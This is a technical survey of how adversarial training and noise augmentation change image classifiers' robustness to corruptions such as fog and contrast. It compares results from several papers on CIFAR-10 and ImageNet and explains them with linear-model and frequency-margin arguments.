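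Dividing each network's accuracy on the altered images by its clean accuracy gives the same ordering as subtraction, which might favor a network with less accuracy to lose. The adversarially trained network kept 83% of its clean accuracy on fog and 88% on contrast, while the ordinary one kept 93% and 85%. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) uses division for the same reason, on photographs with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Its adversarially trained ImageNet networks kept a smaller share of their accuracy than ordinary ones did, so such networks can remain worse after this correction on changes other than fog.

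Gaussian augmentation reduced clean accuracy by less than 3 points, but it reduced accuracy on fog and contrast by a further 15 and 23 points or so.

How adversarial training appears to affect robustness to contrast depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. The adversarially trained network averages 77.0% on contrast in both papers, and its scores match on every other corruption they both report, so both almost certainly used the same released network. But Ford and colleagues' ordinary network averages 92.2% on contrast, ten points above Yin and colleagues'. It scored about 95% on clean images, so contrast lowered its accuracy by only about 3 points. Compared with that drop, the adversarially trained network's loss of 10.3 points clearly indicates reduced robustness.

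Other ordinary CIFAR-10 networks vary just as much. Kireev and colleagues report 76.4% accuracy on contrast for theirs, and *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports 92.1%. Across all four networks, accuracy on contrast spans 16 points, while accuracy on fog spans only about 3, from 88.5% to 91.8%. An ordinary network's robustness to contrast evidently depends on details of architecture, preprocessing or training that these comparisons don't control. This problem affects the fog result much less. Settling the question for contrast requires varying the adversarial budget while holding everything else fixed.

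### Smaller training budgets

Kireev and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had underrated adversarial training because they tested released models, whose perturbation budgets weren't chosen for robustness to corruptions. They compared budgets using an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, average accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.5% from ordinary training. With a budget of 1/255, it was 82.7%, and accuracy on clean images was still 93.3%.

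Their single-corruption results come from training with an ℓ2 budget, which limits the norm of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, so most of the budgets in this table are very small by comparison.

| Training budget (ℓ2) | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | Average of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
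| 0 (ordinary) | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 93.3% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 59.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 93.2% | 78.2% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 85.4% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 79.0% | 73.7% |

Accuracy on fog and contrast fell with each increase in the budget, starting with the smallest. At 0.1, the budget with the best average accuracy, the network had lost 1.5 points on clean images, 11 on fog and 13 on contrast. Its accuracy on contrast was 30.1 points below its clean accuracy, compared with a gap of 18.7 points for the ordinary network. Because only the budget differed, this is stronger evidence than the comparison between separately trained networks, and it supports the view that adversarial training reduces robustness to contrast as well as fog. Accuracy on brightness hardly fell until the budget was large enough to damage clean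 accuracy.

Adversarial training protected against noise much larger than the training budget. The most severe Gaussian noise has an average ℓ2 norm of 5.3, more than fifty times the budget of 0.1. Even this small budget lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, so a developer can reduce those losses by training against weaker attacks but can't avoid them.

Accuracy on fog and contrast can also fall when training doesn't use an attack. Kireev and colleagues trained a network on clean images with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, and its accuracy fell to 83.1% on fog and 68.1% on contrast. Adding Gaussian noise to every training image gave 71.5% on fog and 58.4% on contrast. Adding noise to only half the images in each batch gave 78.7% and 66.3%, even though that noise was twice as strong, so some of the damage from Gaussian augmentation comes from never showing the network a clean image.

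AdvProp trains on both clean and adversarial images but keeps separate normalization layers for each, and uses only the layers for clean images after training. A network trained this way scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as the ordinary network, and 82.9% on average. It still lost 8 points on contrast, and its 77.0% accuracy on Gaussian noise was lower than that of the network with the ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

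*Stylized Adversarial Defense* tests TRADES on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. The TRADES network scored 60.3% on fog and 43.1% on contrast, compared with 91.8% and 92.1% for an ordinarily trained network. The paper's own defence, another form of adversarial training, scored 86.9% and 88.9%, so training on adversarial images doesn't always cause large losses.

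*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers 6,466 network designs, all adversarially trained. All of them were robust to the mildest corruptions, but they were not robust to fog or contrast corruption at the highest severity. The designs that best resisted adversarial attacks also tended to do better on severe fog, with a rank correlation of about 0.92. Because every design was adversarially trained, this doesn't suggest that adversarial training helps with fog. The designs that best resisted attacks may have just been better classifiers. On severe contrast corruption, the designs that were more robust to attacks tended to do worse, with a correlation of about −0.56.

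### Gaussian augmentation on ImageNet and the effect of compression

The same losses appeared on ImageNet when researchers applied the corruptions in memory. Yin and colleagues found that Gaussian augmentation lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 57.2% to 47.4% on fog and from 44.5% to 35.8% on contrast, while raising it from 44.9% to 69.6% on Gaussian noise. Clean accuracy fell by only 2 points. With a different network, Inception v3, Ford and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 59.9% to 54.0% on fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on contrast.

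The loss almost disappears on the published ImageNet-C files because of their JPEG compression. Ford and colleagues ran the same two networks on those files. The results below are averages over the five levels.

| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, in memory | 59.9% | 54.0% | −5.9 |
| Fog, JPEG files | 52.4% | 52.3% | −0.1 |
| Contrast, in memory | 45.2% | 39.0% | −6.2 |
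| Contrast, JPEG files | 35.9% | 35.8% | −0.2 |

Compression leaves faint, fine-grained artefacts, which a network trained on noise tolerates better. Compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 7.5 points on fog and 9.2 on contrast, but lowered the noise-trained network's by only 1.7 and 3.2. This difference cancels the disadvantage on fog of the noise-trained network, which was ahead at the mildest levels. The ordinary network kept a lead only at the two most severe levels.

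Testing only on the JPEG files can make noise training look harmless on fog. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) used those files and found that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise lowered its accuracy on fog only from 46% to 44% and left its accuracy on contrast at 39%. Compression is probably part of the reason the changes were so small. They also left half of each training batch clean, which Kireev and colleagues found reduced the losses on CIFAR-10, in tests where compression was not a factor.

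### Adversarially trained ImageNet networks

Neither Ford and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested adversarial training on ImageNet. Ford and colleagues explained that nobody had yet released a robust ImageNet model. Rusak and colleagues tested two robust models that other groups had since trained, and found much larger losses in accuracy than on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast | Brightness |
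|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 29.3% | 38.7% | 45.8% | 39.1% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 20.5% | 21.4% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 35.7% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 42.8% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 35.2% | 22.1% | 4.6% | 9.3% | 58.8% |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50's lower clean accuracy explains only a small part of its drop on fog. It scored 60.5% on clean images, against about 75% for the ordinary ResNet-50. It lost about 55 points to fog and 53 to contrast, while the ordinary network lost about 29 and 36. These tests used the JPEG files, but compression doesn't explain the drop either. The adversarially trained network still scored 56.3% on the benchmark's own JPEG corruption, which compresses images much more heavily. Because it tolerates compression well, the files probably make its disadvantage on fog look smaller than it is.

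On ImageNet, adversarial training caused the losses that the frequency account predicts at low frequencies but did not bring all the gains it predicts at high ones. Neither adversarially trained network beat its ordinary counterpart on Gaussian noise, and both did far worse on defocus blur, which removes fine detail. Even after the correction for clean accuracy, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy to defocus blur than the ordinary one did. Adversarial training did raise the ResNet-50's accuracy on glass blur, from 26.8% to 30.8%, and on pixelated images, from 44.8% to 53.4%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a comparison of many ImageNet models, also reports that those trained with PGD became less robust to low-frequency corruptions such as contrast.

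A well-chosen budget might avoid the overall decline. Kireev and colleagues searched for the best budgets on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and average accuracy on the corruptions rose slightly, from 47.5% to 47.7% with an ℓ∞ budget and 48.4% with an ℓ2 one. Accuracy under fog and contrast probably still fell, as it did in their CIFAR-10 experiments even though the average rose.

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy under fog. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, Rusak and colleagues found that the ℓ∞ adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues raised accuracy on fog from 50% to 63% but cut it on brightness from 88% to 27%. Ford and colleagues observe that this network seems to resist small perturbations by thresholding its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Thresholding would fail when a change in brightness pushes the background across the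 threshold. A digit network with ℓ2 adversarial training lost accuracy on both fog and brightness.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often report only an average over the corruptions, which can't show whether accuracy fell on fog. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared five forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 8/255. Average accuracy on the corruptions ranged from 69.0% to 76.7%. For four of the five methods, this average was 7 to 8 points below clean accuracy, so most of the difference between those four comes from their clean accuracy.

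Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with attention layers, may respond differently to training on noise. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tunes these networks on images with Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur, which it calls adversarial training although no attack chooses the perturbations. Each kind of fine-tuning improved accuracy on the corruption it used, did not affect accuracy on the other, and barely changed accuracy on clean images. In the convolutional networks of Yin and colleagues, training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 79.1%. Architecture may not explain the difference, because Yin and colleagues used noise throughout training instead of fine-tuning existing networks.

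Standard adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog in every CIFAR-10 study that reports fog separately, and the 2020 results for ImageNet are more extreme. Those networks are all convolutional, and how much fog harms an adversarially trained vision transformer remains an open question. An average score would not answer it, because the average can rise while accuracy on fog falls. Rusak and colleagues tested a version of AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 22.2%, compared with 21.1% for the ordinary version, but its accuracy on fog was only 4.3%, compared with 18.1%.

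## Why training against small perturbations suppresses high-frequency features

A linear classifier can reproduce the main pattern in these results. Training it on noisy inputs makes it more accurate on noisy images and less accurate when the coarse content of an image changes. Noise of a given size hides weak patterns more than strong ones, and in photographs the weak patterns are mostly the fine ones. Training against worst-case perturbations has much the same effect. Deep networks differ from linear classifiers in several ways, but measurements of their decision boundaries support the linear account's main prediction.

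### The best weights for noisy images

Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and an image consists of one number x_k for each frequency k. Within a class, x_k follows a normal distribution with mean yμ_k and variance s_k², independently of the other frequencies. A linear classifier multiplies each x_k by a weight w_k, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Its accuracy is

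Φ( Σ w_k μ_k / √(Σ w_k² s_k²) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The weights that maximise this are, up to a common factor,

w_k = μ_k / s_k²

A weak signal can therefore have a large weight, provided that it varies very little within each class.

Now add independent noise of variance σ² to every pixel. A Fourier transform that preserves lengths spreads this noise evenly, so every x_k gains the same extra variance, and the best weights become

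w_k = μ_k / (s_k² + σ²)

The weight hardly changes at frequencies where s_k² is much larger than σ², but it falls steeply where s_k² is smaller. Photographs have the least power at high frequencies, so the weight falls most there.

Squared error leads to the same weights by another route. If the noise ξ has mean zero and is independent of the image, then

E[ (y − w·(x + ξ))² ] = E[ (y − w·x)² ] + σ²‖w‖₂²

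Training a linear model on noisy images is the same as training it on clean ones with a penalty on the squared weights, a method known as ridge regression. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended this to nonlinear networks, showing that with squared error and small noise, training on noisy inputs amounts to penalising the squared derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. In a linear model, those derivatives are the weights, so the penalty is the same as in ridge regression.

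Image classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. For cross-entropy, Bishop finds that the penalty divides each squared derivative by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. For a linear classifier with a logistic output, the penalty is p(1 − p)‖w‖₂², which is close to zero for any image that the classifier labels confidently. The proof also ignores all but the lowest-order effects of the noise, which is doubtful for the noise used on CIFAR-10 because it typically moves an image much farther than the distance to its nearest error.

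### The best weights under attack

For an ℓ∞ attack it is easier to let w stand for the classifier's weights on the pixels. The attacker tries to lower y w·x, the score for the correct class, by adding a perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. Pixel i contributes y w_i δ_i, and the lowest value the attacker can give this is −ε|w_i|. Adding up the pixels gives

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y w·(x + δ) = y w·x − ε‖w‖₁

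where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the budget limits the ℓ2 norm of δ instead, the attacker can lower the score by ε‖w‖₂.

To see how this cost depends on frequency, let the weights form a single wave across d pixels, scaled to an ℓ2 norm of one. They are then √(2/d) times a cosine, and the average absolute value of a cosine is 2/π, so

‖w‖₁ ≈ d × √(2/d) × 2/π ≈ 0.90√d

The result does not depend on frequency, except for a few waves that the pixel grid samples at only a few points of their cycle. A checkerboard gives √d, and a wave that repeats every four pixels gives between 0.71√d and √d, depending on its position. Weights that mix many waves give about 0.80√d. The attack therefore does about the same damage to the classifier at every frequency, while the signal in photographs weakens as frequency rises.

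When ‖w‖₁ is roughly a fixed multiple of ‖w‖₂, an ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by about t‖w‖₂, with t proportional to ε. The weights that maximise accuracy under such an attack are

w_k = μ_k / (s_k² + λ)

where λ grows with t. This is the formula for noise, with λ in place of σ². The approximation is worse for weights confined to a small patch of m pixels, whose ℓ1 norm is closer to √m than to √d. An ℓ∞ budget thus penalises small local details less than it penalises broad waves with the same ℓ2 norm.

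Several papers treat adversarial training of linear models as a penalty of this kind. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) does so for linear classifiers, but proves only an upper bound on the training objective for nonlinear ones. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) finds the same ℓ1 term when a linear model predicts a number instead of a class. When a linear regression has more parameters than training examples, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that adversarial training with any budget below a certain threshold selects the set with the smallest norm, so even a tiny budget can change what the model learns.

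Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) state the corresponding result for classification in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. If a linear classifier can label every training image correctly, then among the linear classifiers that give every image a score of at least 1 for its correct class, the one that stays correct under the largest ℓ∞ perturbations has the smallest ℓ1 norm.

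### An example with two bands

The numbers in this example are invented. The low band has a signal of μ = 1 and a spread of s = 1. The high band has a tenth of the signal (μ = 0.1) but a twentieth of the spread (s = 0.05). A classifier that used only the low band would be right 84% of the time, and one that used only the high band would be right 98%.

The table gives the accuracy of three classifiers on clean inputs and under three changes. The noise has σ = 0.4 in each band. The attack can move an input by a total distance of 0.4 in whichever direction does the most harm. The change in the last column shifts the low band by 1 against the correct class, which cancels that band's signal on average.

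| Training | Weights (low, high) | Clean | Noise | Attack | Low band shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 40 | 98.7% | 62% | 0% | 96% |
| On noise | 0.86, 0.62 | 86% | 83% | 72% | 53% |
| On attacks | 1, 0.26 | 85% | 83% | 73% | 51% |

The ordinary classifier gives the high band forty times as much weight as the low one, so modest noise in that band dominates the total. Training on noise cuts the ratio from 40 to about 0.7. Accuracy rises by 21 points under noise but falls by 13 on clean inputs, because the classifier no longer uses most of its best evidence. It also has little other evidence to use when the low band changes, and its accuracy in the last column is close to guessing. Training on attacks lowers the ratio slightly more and has the same effect on the weights as training on noise of about σ = 0.8. Which band the classifier favours depends on the perturbations used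 in training, and training only on shifts of the low band would favour the high band.

Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two normally distributed classes and an ℓ2 attack. They attribute the vulnerability to a mismatch between how the data vary and how the budget measures distance. In their worst case, the gradient of the robust classifier aligns better with the direction between the class means. The same happens in the two-band example, where training on noise reduces the angle between the weights and that direction from 83 degrees to 30.

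In CIFAR-10, one colour channel has 1,024 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change the coefficient of any one wave by 0.90 × 32 × 8/255, or about 0.9. As a rough model, suppose that pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and that power falls exactly as 1/k². A wave with k cycles then has a typical coefficient of about 1.8/k. The attacker can cancel a typical wave at two cycles and change one at eight cycles by four times its usual size. The attacker must share one budget among all the waves, though, so cancelling one leaves little for the rest.

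Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes each coefficient by only about 0.1, which by the formula above would reduce the weight at eight cycles by about a sixth. This may be why the noise-trained CIFAR-10 network that Krishnamachari and colleagues tested still depended heavily on fine detail, while their adversarially trained one did not.

### Where the linear model stops applying

Linear classifiers are poor at recognising images. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, trained several linear networks on CIFAR-10 and got between 35% and 41% accuracy, compared with 92% for an 18-layer residual network. One reason is that objects appear in different places. Moving a frog by a few pixels can swap the light and dark bands of a fine wave but barely changes a coarse one. So the signal μ_k at high frequencies,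 averaged over many frogs, is close to zero, even if the texture of the skin identifies the animal. A deep network can detect that texture wherever it appears, but a linear classifier can't, because its weight on each pixel is fixed.

For a small enough budget, though, the gradient again takes the place of the weights, and the worst loss an attacker can cause is approximately

L(x) + ε‖∇_x L‖₁

Adversarial training still penalises large gradients at every frequency, but the gradient differs from image to image, so there is no longer a simple formula for the best network.

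The linear model also fails to explain why Gaussian augmentation greatly reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks on low-contrast images. Lowering the contrast multiplies every x_k by the same factor, which leaves the sign of the total unchanged, so a linear classifier of this kind would make no new errors. A nonlinear network trained with noise may learn to ignore faint patterns in general, including the useful patterns in a low-contrast image. Fog both adds a low-frequency shift and lowers contrast, and the linear model accounts only for the shift.

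### Measuring the distance to the boundary in each band

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measure how far an image lies from a deep network's decision boundary in a chosen set of directions, and call this distance the margin. For each image, they look for the smallest perturbation, by ℓ2 norm, that changes the predicted label while using only a small block of DCT frequencies. They use the DeepFool attack because it searches for a short route to the boundary, whereas PGD only keeps the perturbation within a fixed size limit. A large margin in a band means that the network is insensitive to that band.

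The method was first checked on artificial data with a known answer: 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, where the classes differed in one direction and the other 99 contained only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified every test point correctly. Its median margin was 2.5 in the informative direction and 102 in a three-dimensional space drawn at random from the noise directions. In a three-dimensional space drawn from all 100 dimensions, which overlaps slightly with the informative direction, the median was 28. The measurement therefore works well only if the chosen directions roughly match the features. DCT frequencies do this for photographs, whereas margins measured in random directions did not differ between parts of the image space.

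On MNIST and ImageNet, ordinary networks had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were more even, which suggests those networks use features from the whole spectrum. Consistent with this difference, the recent paper *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* finds that PGD perturbations against an ordinarily trained vision transformer on ImageNet contain less high-frequency energy than those against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. The ImageNet perturbations are still stronger at middle frequencies than those against an adversarially trained transformer.

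To test whether this pattern comes from the data or the architecture, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high DCT frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the result. The flipped images look meaningless to people, but a ResNet-50 still reached 68.1% accuracy on flipped ImageNet, compared with 76.2% on the normal version. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins also flipped, though not exactly. The low-frequency boundaries of ordinary networks must therefore come largely from the data.

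They also removed features directly by deleting every CIFAR-10 frequency outside the lower half in each direction. A DenseNet-121 trained on these blurred images became almost insensitive to high frequencies. In the highest band, 95% of test images had a margin above 5. The network still scored 89.7% on unfiltered test images, about 3 points below an ordinary DenseNet. The ordinary DenseNet scored only 27.5% on the blurred images, so it depended heavily on fine detail. Other architectures depended on it less, with a ResNet-18 scoring 47.0% and a VGG-19 scoring 61.4%.

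A few more epochs on blurred images made an ordinary network insensitive to high frequencies. In a further experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of low-pass and high-pass images, after which it classified 57.3% of the high-pass images correctly. After 30 epochs on low-pass images alone, its accuracy on high-pass images fell to 10.0%, which is chance level. Another 30 epochs on the mixture raised it to 59.1%. High-frequency boundaries thus disappear once the training images no longer contain the features that support them, even when the boundaries don't reduce accuracy on the remaining images.

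The linear argument is about weak signals. Frequency matters only because it separates weak signals from strong ones in photographs, so other ways of separating them should give similar results. In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) used the singular value decomposition, which writes each colour channel as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. They tested ResNet-50s on images rebuilt from only the strongest patterns. The accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet network rose sharply as the number of patterns grew from 50 to 100, although the added patterns mean little to a person. An adversarially trained network needed fewer patterns and was more accurate than the ordinary one when few were kept. This isn't fully independent evidence, because removing the weaker patterns also tends to blur the image.

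### Why small changes to the training images have a large effect

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then measured margins in networks trained against ℓ2 PGD attacks, with budgets of 2 for MNIST, 1 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. On all three datasets, margins were larger than in ordinary networks, and the increase was greatest at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network had stopped using high-frequency features that the ordinary one relied on.

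The linear model predicts the observed increase in margin at high frequencies, but not the increase across all frequencies. In the two-band example, training on attacks raises the typical high-band margin from 0.1 to 4 but lowers the low-band margin from 5 to about 1. In ordinary deep networks, decision boundaries pass very close to images even at low frequencies, and adversarial training evidently moves those boundaries farther away too.

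A margin is also inversely related to sensitivity, so when a network is already almost insensitive to a band, a small further drop in sensitivity can raise the margin greatly. This matters most on ImageNet, where the ordinary network's high-frequency margin was already far larger than the training budget. The largest increase in margin there need not be in the band where sensitivity fell most.

Throughout adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies and hardly any at high ones, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of training to the exact position of the training images. They argue that moving the images slightly in one direction can make a network insensitive in a completely different one.

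A second artificial dataset supports the argument. A network can separate its two classes with a single straight boundary across a narrow gap in one direction, or by using a second direction, in which the classes alternate in widely spaced layers. When the gap was narrower than 0.2, the network used the layers and was almost insensitive to the first direction. Once the gap exceeded 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the straight boundary, whereas the noise formula predicts that weights change gradually. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, and different random starting points gave the same result. Moving the training points by a few tenths along the first direction had therefore changed the boundary along the second.

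The linear model suggests another explanation for the low-frequency perturbations. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack on a linear classifier is proportional to its weights, so it contains only frequencies that the classifier currently uses. If a network began to use a high-frequency feature during adversarial training, the next attacks would exploit that feature and training would suppress it again. The recorded perturbations would then be mostly low-frequency even if the possibility of high-frequency attacks kept the network from using high-frequency features.

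Consistent with this account, Ortega Caro and colleagues report that during ordinary training of a ResNet-18, the adversarial perturbations began at low frequencies and moved towards higher ones as accuracy improved. Adversarial training may stop a network from reaching that later stage. Training only against low-frequency attacks would help decide between the explanations. If the high-frequency margins still rose sharply, that would favour the account of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues.

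The effect can also be local. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it after replacing 100 training images with adversarial versions. The decision boundary moved much farther from those 100 images in the direction of the original attack, but changed far less around 1,000 unmodified ones, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. A linear classifier couldn't make such a local change, since any change to its weights affects every image.

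Suppressing fine features can discard useful information. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) reports that an adversarially trained model classifies both clean and attacked images mainly from their low frequencies, while an ordinary model also gets high confidence from the high frequencies. It argues that the neglected features include valuable information about the objects, and that a network could recover some of it without losing robustness. The two-band example shows why this is difficult for a linear classifier, which must give each feature the same weight on every image.

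### What convolution contributes

Flipping the frequencies of CIFAR-10 also reversed the pattern of margins in adversarially trained networks, as expected if the data determine that pattern. The flip preserves ℓ2 distances, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues adjusted the attack to allow the same changes to the underlying images. Even so, accuracy under attack fell from 54.9% to 42.3% for a DenseNet-121 and from 52.4% to 37.2% for a ResNet-18. They hadn't tuned the training for flipped images, which may account for part of the drop. But an architecture with no bias toward particular frequencies should have performed about equally well on both versions.

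Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, show how such a preference can arise without the explicit penalty on large weights that Godfrey and colleagues studied. They studied networks with no nonlinear steps, whose convolutional filters are as wide as the input. These networks can represent exactly the same linear classifiers as fully connected ones, but gradient descent leads to different solutions. A fully connected network of any depth ends up with the weights that have the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that separate the classes by a fixed amount. A convolutional network with L layers tends towards weights for which

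Σ |ŵ_k|^(2/L)

is small, where ŵ_k is the Fourier coefficient of the overall weights at frequency k. The reason is that successive convolutions multiply the coefficients at each frequency, so several layers can share the work of producing one large coefficient. Deeper networks therefore favour few frequencies here too. Take four waves with coefficients of 1/2 and compare them with a single wave with a coefficient of 1, which has the same ℓ2 norm. With one layer the sums are equal. With two layers the four waves cost twice as much as the single one, and with four layers 2.8 times as much.

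The proof assumes that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights settle on a direction. For networks with more than two layers, it guarantees only that training reaches a point where small changes bring no first-order improvement, which need not be the minimum. Gunasekar and colleagues also note that the narrower filters used in practice can change the result.

Faghri and colleagues conclude that the two-layer network tends towards the linear classifier that tolerates the largest perturbation, where size is measured by the largest Fourier coefficient. The usual attacks limit changes to pixel values instead, so the result doesn't guarantee robustness to them. The result also treats every frequency alike, so any preference for low frequencies has to come from the training images, as in the work of Godfrey and colleagues.

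They also built an attack that limits each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation and can be confined to a band. In their examples against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, high-frequency attacks succeeded with a limit of 8/255, while low-frequency ones failed until the limit was 50/255. Part of this gap may come from the method, because a low-frequency band usually contains fewer waves, so limiting each wave separately allows a smaller total perturbation.

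Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are more sensitive to high frequencies than they should be if convolution favoured low ones in practice. Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the small size of practical filters. By the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, a pattern confined to a few pixels must cover a broad range of frequencies, so a small filter can't respond to low frequencies alone. This argument is less convincing than the experiments, because it doesn't by itself explain a preference for high frequencies. A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels still favours low ones.

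In one of these experiments, every CIFAR-10 image in both the training and the test set contained a faint signal that identified its class, hidden in the low, middle or high frequencies. A network that picked up the signal could score close to 100%. Without it, most of these linear networks score about 41%. The table shows the results for linear networks with three hidden layers.

| Network | Low-frequency signal | Middle | High |
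|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100% | 46% | 41% |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 100% | 40% | 41% |
| Small windows, separate weights at each position | 100% | 47% | 55% |
| Convolutional, small filters | 100% | 94% | 98% |

Only the network that applied the same small filters at every position made full use of the high-frequency signal. Neither small filters nor shared weights were enough on their own. Depth also mattered, since the network with small filters scored only 54% on the high-frequency signal when it had one hidden layer. Adversarial perturbations followed a similar pattern and had the most high-frequency energy in convolutional networks with small filters. On CIFAR-10, then, the usual architecture makes fine features easy to learn, so adversarial training has more of them to suppress.

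On MNIST, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no such difference between architectures. They conclude that the digits contain no useful high-frequency information, but an experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues contradicts this. They deleted the lower half of the DCT frequencies in each direction from every digit, and a ResNet-18 trained on what remained scored 98.7%. The fine detail is enough to identify the digits, but a network trained on complete digits does not need it because the coarse shapes already separate the classes.

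## How the choice of perturbations decides which features count as robust

Whether a feature is robust, as Ilyas and colleagues define it, depends on the set of allowed perturbations. For linear features, one can set a separate perturbation limit for each frequency and calculate the worst case exactly.

### A separate budget for each frequency

Let δ_k be the part of a perturbation at frequency k, and let b_k be the largest size that part may have when the perturbation contains no other frequency. The allowed perturbations are those for which

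Σ |δ_k|² / b_k² ≤ 1

An attacker can put the whole budget on one frequency or split it among several. If every b_k is equal, the perturbation set is an ordinary ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ ball has a different shape, but an ℓ∞ attack does about the same damage to linear weights at nearly every frequency, so equal b_k are a reasonable approximation.

A perturbation changes a linear feature with weights w_k by Σ w_k δ_k. Writing δ_k = b_k η_k turns the allowed set into the ball Σ |η_k|² ≤ 1 and the change into Σ b_k w_k η_k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the attacker can then lower the feature by at most

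√( Σ b_k² |w_k|² )

The attacker reaches this limit by making each δ_k proportional to b_k² w_k. A feature therefore loses little if its weights are on frequencies with small budgets.

Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, study the general form of such sets, ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where Ω is any matrix. For the set above, Ω takes the Fourier transform and divides each coefficient by its budget. They apply the method to malware, credit risk and spam, not images. For Windows malware, they trained networks against perturbations of several shapes but nearly equal average size, then tested them on attacks that modify real programs. Every non-uniform shape gave better protection than the uniform one. One allowed changes only to the features that such attacks can alter, so knowing which features those were helped even without a larger budget.

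### The same two features under two budgets

In the invented two-band example, the low band has a signal of 1 and a spread of 1 within each class, and the high band has a signal of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05. Across both classes, the low band's standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), about 1.41, and the high band's is √(0.1² + 0.05²), about 0.112. Dividing each band by its standard deviation gives two features with variance one, as the definition requires. A budget of b then lowers a feature's correlation with the label by b divided by that band's standard deviation.

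The table compares a flat budget of 0.2 in both bands with a fog-like budget of 1.2 in the low band and 0.02 in the high band.

| Feature | Correlation, unperturbed | Worst case, flat budget | Worst case, fog-like budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 0.71 | 0.57 | −0.14 |
| High band | 0.89 | −0.89 | 0.72 |

Under the flat budget, the low-band feature is robust and the high-band feature is not. Under the fog-like budget, the reverse is true, although the features and the data are the same. A single-band feature is robust exactly when the budget in its band is smaller than its signal. The spread within each class affects the strength of the correlation but not its sign.

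The swap also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. Shrinking the fog-like budget by a factor of six, to 0.2 in the low band and about 0.003 in the high band, makes both features robust, with worst-case correlations of 0.57 and 0.86. A factor of six is realistic because the most severe fog on CIFAR-10 has about six times the largest ℓ2 norm that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Severe fog is therefore far outside the set of perturbations that adversarial training uses, so robustness within that set does not guarantee robustness to severe fog.

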